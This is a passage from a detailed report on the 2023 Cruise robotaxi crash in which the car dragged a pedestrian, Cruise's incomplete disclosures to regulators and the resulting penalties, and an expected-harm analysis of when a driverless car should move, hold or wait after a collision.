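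### Why the drag ended after 20 feet

The pull-over ended early because the woman's body interfered with the wheels, which the car's software classified as a mechanical problem. At 3.8 seconds, the traction control system, which limits wheelspin, activated because she was "physically resisting the motion of the vehicle", according to Exponent. Over the next two seconds, the sensors recorded a growing mismatch between the rotation of the left rear wheel and that of the other wheels. At 5.8 seconds, the mismatch put the car into a *degraded state*, Cruise's term for when a malfunction has reduced what the car can safely do.

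According to the timeline in Luu's notes, the car had registered a failed wheel-speed sensor. The sensor was apparently working, and the wheels were turning at different speeds because the woman's leg was against one of them.

Accounts differ on which wheel was spinning. Exponent attributes the mismatch to the left rear wheel, where a camera image shows the pedestrian's leg. Koopman reads the published graph as showing the left front wheel spinning at perhaps 20 mph. They may be describing different moments, since Koopman refers to the traction control event at 3.8 seconds and Exponent to the mismatch that built up afterward.

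Exponent says the degraded state caused an "immediate stop", but the car took another three seconds to stop, though it had taken only 1.78 seconds to stop from 18.6 mph after the impact. Koopman points out that Cruise's list of degraded states includes one in which the car slows gradually, which fits the timing better. In the next milder state on the list, a car was still supposed to pull over, so this one might have continued if the software had judged the supposed malfunction less serious.

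According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise programmed its cars to keep searching for a safe stopping place for as much as 100 feet or a whole block. This car stopped after 20 feet because of a false diagnosis, which spared the woman up to 80 more feet of dragging. At a meeting the next day, chief executive Kyle Vogt reportedly said it was good that the car had stopped when it did. A person with less contact with the wheels might not have triggered the diagnosis, so the same error can't be relied on to limit dragging in other crashes.

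### Could the car have avoided hitting her?

Cruise said in a blog post that its car "unavoidably struck" the woman. Exponent said more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable". Koopman thinks the car could have avoided it. Much of the disagreement is over when the car should have started to react.

Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had commanded braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, allowing for the delay in the brakes. That is also when she landed in its lane, so a car that waited for her to land would have needed to react instantly. Requiring a system to have no reaction time is not realistic, though Koopman is right that an instant reaction was physically possible.

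Earlier braking could have reduced the harm even if the car still hit her. The car commanded braking 0.53 seconds after she landed and lost only 0.5 mph before hitting her. Exponent acknowledges that the impact could have been less severe but did not estimate by how much. As a rough illustration, if the car had commanded braking 0.2 seconds after she landed and then braked at 0.8 to 1.2 g (1 g is the acceleration of gravity), it would have hit her at about 11 to 14 mph instead of 18.6 mph, with roughly half the energy.

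The Cruise car had better opportunities to avoid hitting the pedestrian before she landed. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, in full view of the Cruise car's cameras. By Exponent's cutoff, the driving system could have commanded braking up to 2.1 seconds after that first collision and still missed her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the crash might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's collision. The omitted pages may explain the discrepancy, but the published figures support Koopman.

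An even earlier warning came 4.8 seconds before the impact, when the paths the system predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. The system checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, and predicted that neither would. Exponent lists this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor.

Cruise staff thought it unreasonable to expect a car to foresee that a pedestrian in the next lane would end up in front of it. They have a point about the prediction at 4.8 seconds, because pedestrians and cars constantly come close to each other in a city, and a robotaxi that braked hard each time would endanger the traffic behind it. But an actual collision a few feet away is rare, and slowing down for one makes sense even if nobody can predict where the pedestrian will go.

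Koopman also criticizes how the car approached the crosswalk. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but he notes that she might have seen the Nissan and run back. He thinks the acceleration was inconsistent with a California rule on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks. The rule as he quotes it also allows drivers to take "any other action" necessary for the pedestrian's safety, so it is debatable whether the car violated it. In any case, a slower approach would have left the car farther from her when she fell.

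#### What a human driver would have done

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It relied on *perception-response time*, the time a driver takes to notice a hazard, identify it, decide what to do and begin to act. For an unexpected hazard at night, it used 2 to 3 seconds. Some drivers might also not have seen the Nissan hit her because glare or the pillar beside the windshield blocked their view.

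By Exponent's cutoff, a driver who braked two seconds after the Nissan hit the woman would just have stopped in time, but one who took 2.5 seconds would not. Drivers who reacted slightly too late would have hit her at reduced speed. Exponent's conclusion therefore holds for most of the reaction times it used, but not for the quickest. Exponent itself says that some reasonable drivers would have recognized that they had to respond to the collision in the next lane.

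Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent excuses the late braking because a human could not have reacted in time, although developers promote driverless cars partly for their sensors and fast reactions. His objection is a fair criticism of the industry's claims, but both comparisons are useful, because the car may have done no worse than many people would have and still did worse than its sensors allowed.

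Exponent wrote that an alert and attentive driver would have known that an impact of some sort had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. Fox Business summarized the report as saying that a human would have performed better than the robotaxi. That summary is accurate for the pull-over, but Exponent did not say the same about the first impact.

### Which injuries came from the pull-over

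Before the pull-over began, the Nissan hit the woman at 21.7 mph and threw her onto the road. The Cruise car then hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with one of its wheels, so it would have caused some of her injuries even if it had stayed stopped instead of pulling over. If it braked evenly after hitting her, it traveled about 24 feet before first coming to a stop, most of it after the wheel had run over her. It is unclear how far she moved with the car over that distance.

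Physical evidence at the scene indicates that the pull-over injured her further. A Cruise contractor who took more than 100 photographs and videos that night reported blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car stopped. The contractor also reported a trail of blood along the car's path. Cruise's staff described the pull-over as covering one to two car lengths, so the farthest marks may come from the first impact, while the trail is consistent with her being dragged. These distances were estimated by eye and cannot precisely separate the impact from the pull-over.

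Koopman says the pull-over "undoubtedly" led to a severe increase in the pedestrian's injuries. Fortune (2024) also attributes severe injuries to the drag. The DMV was more cautious, writing in its suspension order that the maneuver had increased the risk of further injury and "may have caused" it. Cruise attributed her serious injuries to the whole sequence of events. None of them published medical evidence showing which injuries came from the Nissan, the Cruise car's first impact or the drag.

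The pull-over almost certainly added to the woman's injuries, since the car dragged her over pavement for seven seconds with a wheel turning against her leg, but how much it added is unknown. If the car had stayed where it first stopped, it would not have dragged her, but she would still have been badly injured and firefighters would still have had to free her from underneath it.

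## What Cruise told regulators and how the pull-over was repaired

A human driver hit the woman first, but Cruise's software later moved the robotaxi again with her underneath. Officials needed to know about this second movement to judge the rule that made the robotaxi pull over and to ask whether Cruise's other cars would do the same. If they knew only about the collisions, they might have concluded that the robotaxi had been unlucky. Cruise's other cars kept driving under the same pull-over rule for more than three weeks after the crash.

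### What Cruise knew by the next morning

Most of what follows comes from Quinn Emanuel's January 2024 report. The law firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It found no conclusive evidence that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging on the night of the crash. Remote staff had seen the car pulling over, and a contractor had photographed a trail of blood, but that information does not seem to have reached the people deciding what to say.

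At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, Matthew Wood, the director of systems integrity, wrote in Cruise's emergency chat channel that the car had moved again after the impact. He had worked this out from data at the remote assistance center. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved, and Wood replied, "I believe so." The channel had 77 members at the time. Staff discussed the movement at a 6 a.m. crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45.

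The clearest evidence was a 45-second recording from nine of the car's cameras. It was available at 2:14 a.m., but staff did not receive the link until 6:28 because Cruise's system did not notify anyone until it had processed the rest of the car's data. Before then, the longest video they had was 14 seconds and ended before the pull-over.

Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Overnight, before the communications team knew about the second movement, it had drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Senior leaders decided that morning not to update the company's public statement. The communications team kept giving reporters its line into the afternoon, after its senior members had learned what happened, along with a video that stopped at the point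 of impact.

*Forbes* reported the dragging on October 6, citing Peskin, the president of the Board of Supervisors. Quinn Emanuel believes this was the first public report of it. Cruise had chosen not to answer the reporter's questions, and it dropped the "complete stop" line only on October 13, after a company lawyer objected.

Cruise's engineers and safety staff also asked on October 3 whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided that the data did not justify grounding it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The regulators could not question this decision about public safety while they did not know about the drag.

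### The briefings of October 3

Cruise contacted several groups of officials that day. Its staff planned to play the 45-second video and then answer questions, reasoning that "the video speaks for itself". Nobody from Cruise brought up the drag at any of the briefings.

| Officials | What they saw | Did they discuss the drag? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, morning | The full video, with connection problems | No |
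| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | A video that froze or went blank; Cruise sent a full copy at 1:40 p.m. | No |
| DMV and California Highway Patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed | No |
| CPUC, about 12:30 p.m., by phone | No video; Cruise's employee says he offered one, and the CPUC's analyst denies it | No |
| SFMTA, police and fire departments, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, several times | Yes, after officials asked |

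Before the NHTSA briefing, Cruise's staff prepared to explain why the car moved. According to notes from their preparatory meeting, deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick called it the "biggest issue candidly". NHTSA had also emailed Cruise that morning, asking it to cover how the car was controlled before and "following impact". This weakens the defense that officials could have asked about the movement, because NHTSA in effect already had.

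During the briefing, Wood's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. At least two participants recalled that he also paused it after the impact to take questions and never resumed it. Accounts differ on whether he volunteered or agreed that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. He probably meant after the final stop, when firefighters wanted the car to stay put. Nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had already moved with the pedestrian under it.

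Whether the DMV saw the full video remains disputed. Most of the Cruise participants who remembered the video said Wood had played all of it, though some were unsure how much the officials could see. The DMV says the footage ended with the car's first stop, and one Cruise participant agreed that Wood did not show the full video. Cruise's analysts examined Wood's computer but could not settle the question.

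Wood recalled telling the DMV that the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition", and a colleague also recalled this. Even if he did, officials would not have learned from the phrase that the car had dragged a woman, because it describes only what the software was trying to do. Cruise also used the phrase in written answers to the CPUC on October 19, saying the car had "attempted to achieve a minimal risk condition (MRC) by pulling out of the lane". Cruise attached the video but did not mention the dragging in its answers.

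The afternoon briefing for the city's agencies went differently because the video worked. A fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and Cruise confirmed that it had. This exchange is the best evidence for Cruise's approach, since a clear recording did reveal the drag. But the official's question also gave Cruise reason to check what the DMV and NHTSA had understood that morning, and Cruise didn't check. The DMV later said it had learned of the movement from another agency.

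Some employees were apparently relieved that the DMV had not noticed. One interviewee recalled hearing that a participant had said "we dodged a bullet", though accounts of such remarks are secondhand.

The DMV asked for a fuller video on October 10. Three days later, Cruise showed the department a nine-minute recording that left out footage from the lower front cameras, which had the clearest views of the impact and the pull-over. Officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video the same day. At a meeting on October 16, a DMV representative said Cruise had misled the agency.

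### The written reports to NHTSA

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems within one day and to update the report after 10 and 30 days. The description must cover "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Some Cruise employees thought they had to describe only the collision itself, which is hard to reconcile with that wording.

Cruise's one-day report left out both the pull-over and the drag. The paralegal who drafted it said he had not known about either. But company policy required Fenrick to approve the draft, and Fenrick had discussed the car's movement as the biggest issue a few hours earlier.

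For the ten-day report, the same paralegal asked colleagues for updates on the crash and on the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, meaning only her condition, but the paralegal thought the answer covered both. He filed the report with its old description and a statement that there was nothing new. By then, *Forbes* had published its story and NHTSA had received the full video days earlier. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that a lawyer had reviewed the report.

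In its 30-day report, filed on November 3, Cruise disclosed that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary". General Motors had urged Cruise to add this disclosure. Cruise's chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, ordered it despite the doubts of a company lawyer, who expected the recall filing to cover the same facts.

### The suspension of October 24, 2023

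The DMV suspended Cruise's permission to operate driverless cars on October 24, effective immediately. One reason it gave was that other Cruise cars might, like this one, respond unsafely in a crash involving a pedestrian. It also said that Cruise's failure to disclose the pull-over had made it harder for the DMV to judge whether the cars were safe. Cruise could still test cars with safety drivers.

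To get the suspension lifted, Cruise had to provide an analysis of the crash's root cause, show how it had tested any changes, and explain why it had not initially shared complete data. Vogt had called the DMV's director that morning to appeal and, by his own account, asked whether the department wanted to suspend a permit over a "human led accident". A human driver caused the first collision, but not the pull-over.

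Cruise paused its driverless service in every city on October 26. The next day, it told NHTSA that the pause was meant to earn public trust and that no new incident on the road had prompted it. In its recall filing a week later, Cruise gave another reason, a new estimate of how often the software might injure someone.

### The recall

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated November 2, covers the driverless software on 950 cars. Cruise or General Motors owned all of them, so Cruise had no outside owners to notify and could make the repair with a software update.

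The recall concerned the *Collision Detection Subsystem*, the software that rated a collision and determined whether the car pulled over or stayed put. According to the filing, the software made the car pull over in many cases. Cruise defined the defect as pulling over after a collision when this was "not the desired post-collision response", and said it could happen when the car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

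Under this definition, pulling over after a collision was still generally acceptable, and the fault was choosing to do so after the wrong collision. NHTSA described the danger more broadly in its recall notice, *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), saying that additional movement could increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

Cruise said that with the update, its car "would have remained stationary" on October 2. It did not explain how the new software determined whether the car should move. The update might have made the software better at locating an impact, or it might have kept the car still after any collision that could involve a person. Only the second repair would still protect someone when the software located the impact incorrectly. Cruise also did not say whether a remote human had to approve any movement after a crash, which Koopman thought should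 have been the minimum requirement.

#### How often it could happen again

Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and running simulations. It concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Cruise did not publish the calculation behind this estimate.

Cruise had driven somewhat over 5 million miles by the time of the crash. At the estimated rates, the expected number of such collisions over that distance is 0.05 to 0.5. If they occur at random, the chance of at least one is about 5% at the low rate and 39% at the high rate. The crash fits the high rate better, but a single event is weak evidence for it.

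Such a collision, which Vogt called an "edge case", would be rare for a small fleet but not for a very large one. If all of San Francisco's traffic, about 6 million miles a day, ran on the same software under the same conditions, one would happen every 2 to 17 days.

### What the recall left unchanged

The recall changed how the software chose a response after a collision. Cruise listed no changes to the incorrect map label, the tracking of people close to the bumper, or the car's ability to recognize someone underneath it, all of which mattered on October 2. Cruise may have worked on these separately, but the recall did not require it.

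The update also did not address how the cars behaved before a collision. NHTSA had opened an investigation on October 16 into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. On November 27, weeks after Cruise announced the repair, NHTSA was still requesting data on this in its *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023).

NHTSA closed the investigation on January 14, 2025, without publishing a finding on that question. According to its *ODI Resume* (2025), it analyzed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five involved a Cruise car colliding with a pedestrian, and three of these caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the collision. NHTSA closed the case because the recall addressed what the cars did after a crash and because Cruise no longer had any automated cars on public roads.

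NHTSA's injury count does not obviously match Cruise's October 2023 statement that the crash was its first to injure a pedestrian. The agency may have counted later collisions or test drives with a safety driver.

Cruise had installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless ones before they returned to service. A safety driver can intervene after a collision, so tests in the supervised cars could provide only limited evidence of how the repaired software would perform without a driver.

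### Did Cruise mean to mislead regulators?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that anyone at Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. Its best argument is that someone trying to hide the dragging would have had little reason to send NHTSA the full video on October 3 or show it to city agencies that could easily talk to the DMV.

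The finding has serious limits. Cruise and General Motors were the law firm's clients, and the firm did not interview any regulators. It relied mainly on the recollections and messages of Cruise's own staff, some of whom it could not interview after the company laid them off. The firm was still reviewing documents and said its findings might change.

Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors', even though General Motors had pushed for the correction to the 30-day report. He also criticizes the heavy redactions in Exponent's technical analysis, which hid even the number of cameras on the car. He thinks the redactions suggest that Cruise was still deciding for itself what the public deserved to know.

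Smith thinks Cruise's worst conduct was toward reporters and, through them, the public. He argues that the deception became intentional at some point, because leaders knew that their first statement was incomplete and chose not to correct it. The evidence supports him, since Cruise was still telling reporters that the car had come to a "complete stop" hours after its senior communications staff knew this left out part of what happened. The company's intent toward regulators is harder to judge from the briefings alone. Smith also warns that "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" is incomplete, because it omits the human driver who hit her and fled.

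Cruise later admitted to more than Quinn Emanuel had found. The U.S. Department of Justice press release *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation". An admission to prosecutors is stronger evidence about that record than a provisional finding by the company's own lawyers. It does not show that every employee who briefed officials meant to deceive them, and the confusion over the videos may well have been real.

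### Penalties and the end of the service

On December 1, 2023, the CPUC ordered Cruise to show why it should not face sanctions. The commission accused the company of withholding information for 15 days and of misleading the public by claiming to have shared it "proactively". In January 2024, Cruise offered to pay the state $75,000 and to give the commission more data on collisions and minimal risk conditions. Judge Robert Mason rejected Cruise's request to resolve the matter through the commission's mediation program and ordered the company to submit the settlement for approval and answer questions about it at a hearing.

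NHTSA imposed a much larger penalty of $1.5 million under a consent order announced on September 30, 2024 (Fortune, 2024). NHTSA said Cruise had not disclosed the drag in two of its reports. According to the order, Cruise had also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details about the driving system to four of them.

The order required Cruise to submit a plan for better reporting and, according to Engadget's *GM's Cruise fined $1.5 million for omitting details*, to meet with NHTSA every quarter. Its term was two years, and according to Products Liability Law Reporter, NHTSA could extend it by another year.

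The criminal settlement followed on November 14, 2024, a date inferred from Republic World's *General Motors Self-Driving Unit Cruise Admits To Submitting False Report* (2024). Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but don't pursue it while the company keeps to the terms. The agreement lasts three years, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise also had to set up a safety compliance program and report annually to the U.S. Attorney's Office, according to RetailWire's *GM’s Self-Driving Car Company Cruise Admits To Submitting False Report* (2024).

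The two federal penalties totaled $2 million. The suspension probably hurt Cruise more, because it halted the company's driverless business in San Francisco and disrupted its expansion plans. Cruise announced in December 2023 that it was cutting 24% of its workforce, and by January 2024 eleven employees who had been directly or indirectly involved in the briefings had left. General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024, a month after the criminal settlement.

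## When stopping, moving or waiting is the lesser harm

Cruise's software fix changed when a car pulls over after a collision, but the company did not explain how the car should choose between moving and staying put. Either choice can hurt someone, and every developer of driverless cars has to decide in advance how its cars will choose.

If a robotaxi's motor fails and the car stops in front of an ambulance, the stop does harm, but the car had no better option. A minimal risk maneuver is itself the harmful act only if the car could have done something less harmful. The Cruise car that dragged the pedestrian meets this test because it had already stopped and could have stayed there.

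No fallback is safest in every situation. A car with a person under it should stay in its lane rather than pull over, but a car on a Wuhan expressway should pull over, because traffic may hit it from behind. A developer who sets one response in advance is relying on the car to recognize which situation it is in. If the car gets this wrong, anyone nearby bears the risk. This does not mean that fallbacks do more harm than good overall.

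### Moving at once, holding still or waiting for an answer

Suppose a robotaxi has just hit something and stopped in its lane. Let *p* be the chance that a person is under or against the car, and *H* the harm the car would do by moving in that case. Moving at once then has an expected harm of *pH*. Let *h* be the harm of holding still, which includes the blocked traffic and the risk that another vehicle hits the car. Holding is better when *pH* is greater than *h*, or

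*p* > *h*/*H*

Engineers have proposed similar calculations for ordinary driving. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a 2015 patent by Teller and Lombrozo in which an automated car is stuck behind a large truck at an intersection. Changing lanes would give it a better view of the traffic signal but carries a small risk of a crash. The patent's table gives a rear-end collision in the new lane a magnitude of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03%, which multiply to a risk of 3. The car should change lanes if the better view is worth more than the risks.

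Suppose a robotaxi has just been in a collision. As invented numbers, let *H*, the harm of dragging one person, be 100 and the harm of blocking the lane for ten minutes be 0.1, so that dragging one person is as bad as blocking the lane 1,000 times. The car should stay where it is if the chance that someone is under it is higher than 0.1 ÷ 100, or 1 in 1,000.

The car can also wait briefly while a remote human looks through its cameras. At the same rate, waiting 30 seconds in the lane adds an expected harm of 0.005. Suppose the human spots a trapped person 95% of the time, and the car moves if the human sees nobody. Waiting then has an expected harm of about 0.005 + 0.05 × 100*p*, compared with 100*p* for moving at once. Waiting is better when 95*p* is greater than 0.005, or when *p* exceeds about 1 in 19,000.

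| Chance that a person is under or against the car | Harm of moving at once | Harm of waiting 30 seconds for a remote human | Harm of holding for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Each option is best in one row. When *p* is above roughly 1 in 50, holding is better than waiting because the remote human misses one trapped person in twenty. The car should then stay where it is until somebody at the scene has looked underneath.

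False alarms make waiting somewhat less attractive. If the human mistakenly saw a person in one clear scene out of ten and kept the car there for the full ten minutes, waiting would be better than moving at once only when *p* exceeded about 1 in 6,500, which is still a very low threshold after a collision.

On October 2, 2023, Cruise's software treated the object its car had hit as a person outside a vehicle. Even if nine out of ten objects treated this way were debris, *p* would have been 1 in 10, a hundred times the threshold for holding. The car moved again after a twentieth of a second. Koopman wanted a remote human to approve any such movement. He also says that a car should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath. This rule is stricter than the formula, which allows a car to move if *p* is low enough.

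#### When the car is blocking an ambulance

Holding still does much more harm if the car is blocking an ambulance. With *h* at 10 for the same ten minutes, the threshold for holding rises to 1 in 10. If the only choices were to move at once or block the ambulance for ten minutes, a car with a 1-in-20 chance of having somebody underneath should move. A quick check would usually avoid that choice. Blocking the ambulance for thirty seconds while waiting for a remote human would do 0.5 units of harm, and would be better than moving at once if *p* exceeded about 1 in 190.

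Many blockages don't involve a collision. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) describes a report that a driverless car in Austin, Texas, stopped in the road near the scene of a shooting that left three people dead and sent 14 to the hospital. The car obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered it away by hand. The paper gives no evidence that the delay affected any patient. In a case like this, *p* is close to zero, so the car should move as soon as it has a clear path.

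### What the formula leaves out

The formula depends on an accurate estimate of *p*, which is least reliable just after a crash. Koopman points out that a car's body blocks its sensors' view of the areas closest to it and underneath it, and he expects people to be especially hard to detect after a collision. The software may therefore report that the road is clear when the sensors have missed a person.

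Another invented example shows how little such a report may lower *p*. Suppose a person is under or against the car in one out of 20 collisions, and the software misses that person half the time but always reports "clear" when nobody is there. After a "clear" report, *p* is 0.025 ÷ 0.975, or about 1 in 39, which is far above the threshold of 1 in 1,000. A "clear" report would bring *p* below the threshold only if the software missed no more than about one trapped person in 50. A developer who has not measured this miss rate should not let the car move just because the software reports that the area is clear.

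The harm of staying stopped also depends on how many other cars have stopped. One robotaxi stopped in a lane is a nuisance, but several can block an intersection and trap each other, so the total harm may grow faster than the number of cars. A developer who estimates *h* from single-car tests will set it too low for a citywide stall.

Waiting for help also does more harm when many cars stall at once. If the queue for remote assistance grows to 20 minutes, the harm from waiting rises from 0.005 to 0.2, and waiting is better than moving at once only when *p* exceeds about 1 in 475. Waiting is then also worse than a fixed ten-minute hold, because the car blocks the lane for twice as long. A remote check is useful after an isolated collision but can't be the only safeguard during an earthquake or a blackout.

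Even for a single car, *h* can change from minute to minute. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), a study of expert opinions, gives the example of staying behind another vehicle, which may pose little risk at first but become more dangerous as traffic changes. Similarly, Kröger and Brettin say that a stop on the shoulder may not remain safe and should end as soon as possible. A car should therefore keep reconsidering its choice after it has stopped.

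Moving can also hurt people who are not under the car, such as a cyclist coming up beside it. If the expected harm to them is *m*, holding is better when *p* exceeds (*h* − *m*)/*H*. With *m* at 0.05, the threshold in the first example falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If *m* is greater than *h*, the car should hold even when it is certain that nobody is underneath.

Sometimes both options are unacceptable. Kröger and Brettin describe a remote operator who must either leave a car in a dangerous position or order a move that might injure someone. The formula would still identify the lesser harm, but that harm would still be unacceptable. They suggest that a car perhaps should not drive where its fallback could lead to such a choice, even if it can handle normal traffic there. This could rule out many city streets, so a developer would have to decide how likely such an outcome must be before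 a street is off limits.

Using the formula also means weighing a serious injury to one person against delays to many others, and reasonable people could choose a ratio other than 1,000 to 1. A developer who programs a car to pull over after a collision has made such a comparison too, whether or not anyone has written it down.

### Research on choosing a maneuver

ISO's standard on minimal risk maneuvers includes principles for choosing among them. According to *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), a simulation study from Keio University in Japan, the standard generally ranks a road-shoulder stop above an in-lane stop. That order makes sense when the car can detect its surroundings. The study examined what a car should do on a highway when some of its sensors have failed completely.

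#### Treating a blind area as occupied

The Keio researchers modeled a car with one lidar, eight radars and four cameras, and used a hazard analysis to identify which maneuvers become risky when particular sensors fail. If the front cameras fail, for example, the car can no longer detect lane markings, so it should not change lanes or rely on steering to stay in its lane.

When both lidar and radar fail in some direction, the software places a "virtual object" in the blind area. Ahead of the car, the object is stationary and sits at the last recorded position of the vehicle in front, or 200 meters away if there was none. Behind the car, it is a vehicle approaching at the speed limit. The software then calculates how soon the car would collide with each real or virtual object. It chooses among seven maneuvers, from straight braking to a lane change toward the shoulder, and adjusts the braking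 as the situation changes.

The researchers tested this strategy in three simulated highway scenarios. In one, the car had lost its rear sensors while a vehicle 50 meters behind was approaching at 30 meters per second (67 mph). When the car braked steadily at 4 m/s², the vehicle behind hit it after 2.75 seconds. With the adaptive strategy, the car held its speed at first, then braked in stages, which gave the other driver time to react and avoided the collision. The published description may not match the simulation exactly, because the stated speeds and distance imply that the first collision would happen after a little over three seconds. Still, gentler or later braking does give a following driver more time.

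In another scenario, the car could not detect anything ahead and had a real vehicle behind it. It stopped 1.3 meters short of the virtual obstacle. The researchers acknowledge that a closer or faster vehicle behind might have hit the car as it braked for an obstacle that may not have existed. They prioritize threats in front, partly because of how traffic law assigns liability, and say the balance needs more study. In the third scenario, the car waited for a gap before moving toward the shoulder and began its final lane change after about 12 seconds.

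The three simulations cover complete sensor failures on highways, and none includes a person under the car. But treating a blind area as occupied could also help after a city collision. The software could assume that a person is in the hidden space around and under the car until a human confirms it is clear. With that assumption, the Cruise car would have stayed where it was even though it had misjudged where the impact occurred.

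#### How dangerous is sudden braking?

*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) simulates a remotely driven car braking after it loses its connection while another vehicle follows closely. Brettin's 2026 paper summarizes this simulation. It used about 186,000 starting situations, with speeds and distances taken from recordings of real traffic on a straight city street. The driver behind either adjusted continuously to the car ahead or braked fully after a fixed reaction time. Collision rates were high when the remotely driven car braked immediately and substantially.

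A following driver can't see that the car has lost its connection and has no reason to expect the stop. Braking more gently gives that driver more time to react but lengthens the stopping distance, which increases the risk of hitting something ahead or leaving the lane. Brettin and Braun's team considered driving on even worse, because nobody would be in control of the car.

The researchers say the simulations show that such collisions are plausible, but they don't claim to estimate how often they would happen on real roads. The results apply only partly to robotaxis, which can often still slow down gradually or drive to a better place to stop. The study is good evidence that a vehicle shouldn't automatically brake suddenly when it loses its connection, but it provides little evidence against a gradual stop.

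#### What to do after the car has stopped

Kröger and Brettin examined what happens once a car has reached a minimal risk condition. They held two brainstorming sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants and drew "scenario trees" for five of the nearly 30 reasons a car might need a fallback. Each tree starts with a cause, such as a power failure, and branches through yes-or-no questions to different outcomes.

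In most of the cases examined, the car could begin the maneuver safely and reach a minimal risk condition. But in some, it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or in conditions its designers had not intended. Many of the trees ended with the car temporarily returning to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective driving system.

The operator's next step should depend on where the car has stopped. If it is in a highway lane because it has reached the limits of its operational design domain or met something unexpected, Kröger and Brettin want an immediate check on whether it can continue. If it is on the shoulder of a city or country road, the operator can usually leave it there and arrange for someone to collect it. On a highway shoulder, the operator may also leave a working car where it is, because rejoining fast traffic could be riskier than staying.

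The trees can reveal situations that a developer has overlooked, but they do not assign probabilities to the branches. "Most of the cases" therefore means most of the scenarios the participants considered, not most real stops. Kröger and Brettin's method helps list the options, while the Keio strategy compares some of them in real time. Neither provides a measured value of *p* after a collision, which is the formula's most important input.

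### Objections

#### The fault was in perception

Cruise's car would not have dragged the pedestrian if its software had correctly judged where it had hit her, but that does not show that the pull-over was a reasonable maneuver. A car often needs a fallback because its perception has become unreliable, so a fallback that is safe only when perception works well has a design flaw. Koopman makes a similar argument about the faulty map, saying that a system must cope with mapping errors because they are inevitable.

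In his essay for Stanford CIS, Smith distinguishes between the stop a car can attain and the stop people should expect from it. His example is a driving system without an adequate backup power supply. If the main supply fails, the poor design reduces what the car can do but does not lower the standard it should meet. The same reasoning applies to a car that cannot detect a person under its bumper. Its developer cannot excuse the maneuver by pointing to the limits of the sensors, because the developer knew those limits when choosing the maneuver, or should have known them.

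#### These events are rare

Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event", and it was, relative to all the miles its cars had driven. Its rarity is relevant to whether robotaxis are safe enough to operate at all, but much less relevant to what a car should do after a collision.

The formula applies only once a collision has happened. If collisions are rare, the car also rarely has to wait, so the harm from waiting falls along with the benefit. If a fleet has *n* collisions a year, waiting 30 seconds after each one causes a harm of 0.005*n* and prevents an expected harm of 95*pn*. The *n* cancels out, so the threshold for *p* stays at 1 in 19,000 however many collisions the fleet has. Rarity could justify spending less on an expensive new sensor, but it doesn't justify skipping the wait after a crash.

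#### Human drivers do the same

Human drivers double-park, stall in intersections and sometimes drive away after hitting someone, as the Nissan's driver did. San Francisco had no count of how often they obstruct emergency crews. Many drivers also pull over after a minor collision, which is usually the right thing to do.

But a human driver can get out and look under the car before pulling over. A robotaxi without a passenger has nobody on board to check, so copying the human habit of pulling over omits the check that makes it safe. Tandon and colleagues see another difference from human drivers and want future systems to recognize who has authority at a scene and follow spoken or gestured instructions.

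Smith accepts that a human driver might stop in an active lane after a heart attack, or after hitting a deer and being left unable to see. He says this is "only because humans cannot be designed to perform any differently". Developers can add backup sensors or change a fallback rule across a whole fleet. If the rule is bad, every car with that software will repeat the same bad decision in the same circumstances.

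#### Stopping is still the best default

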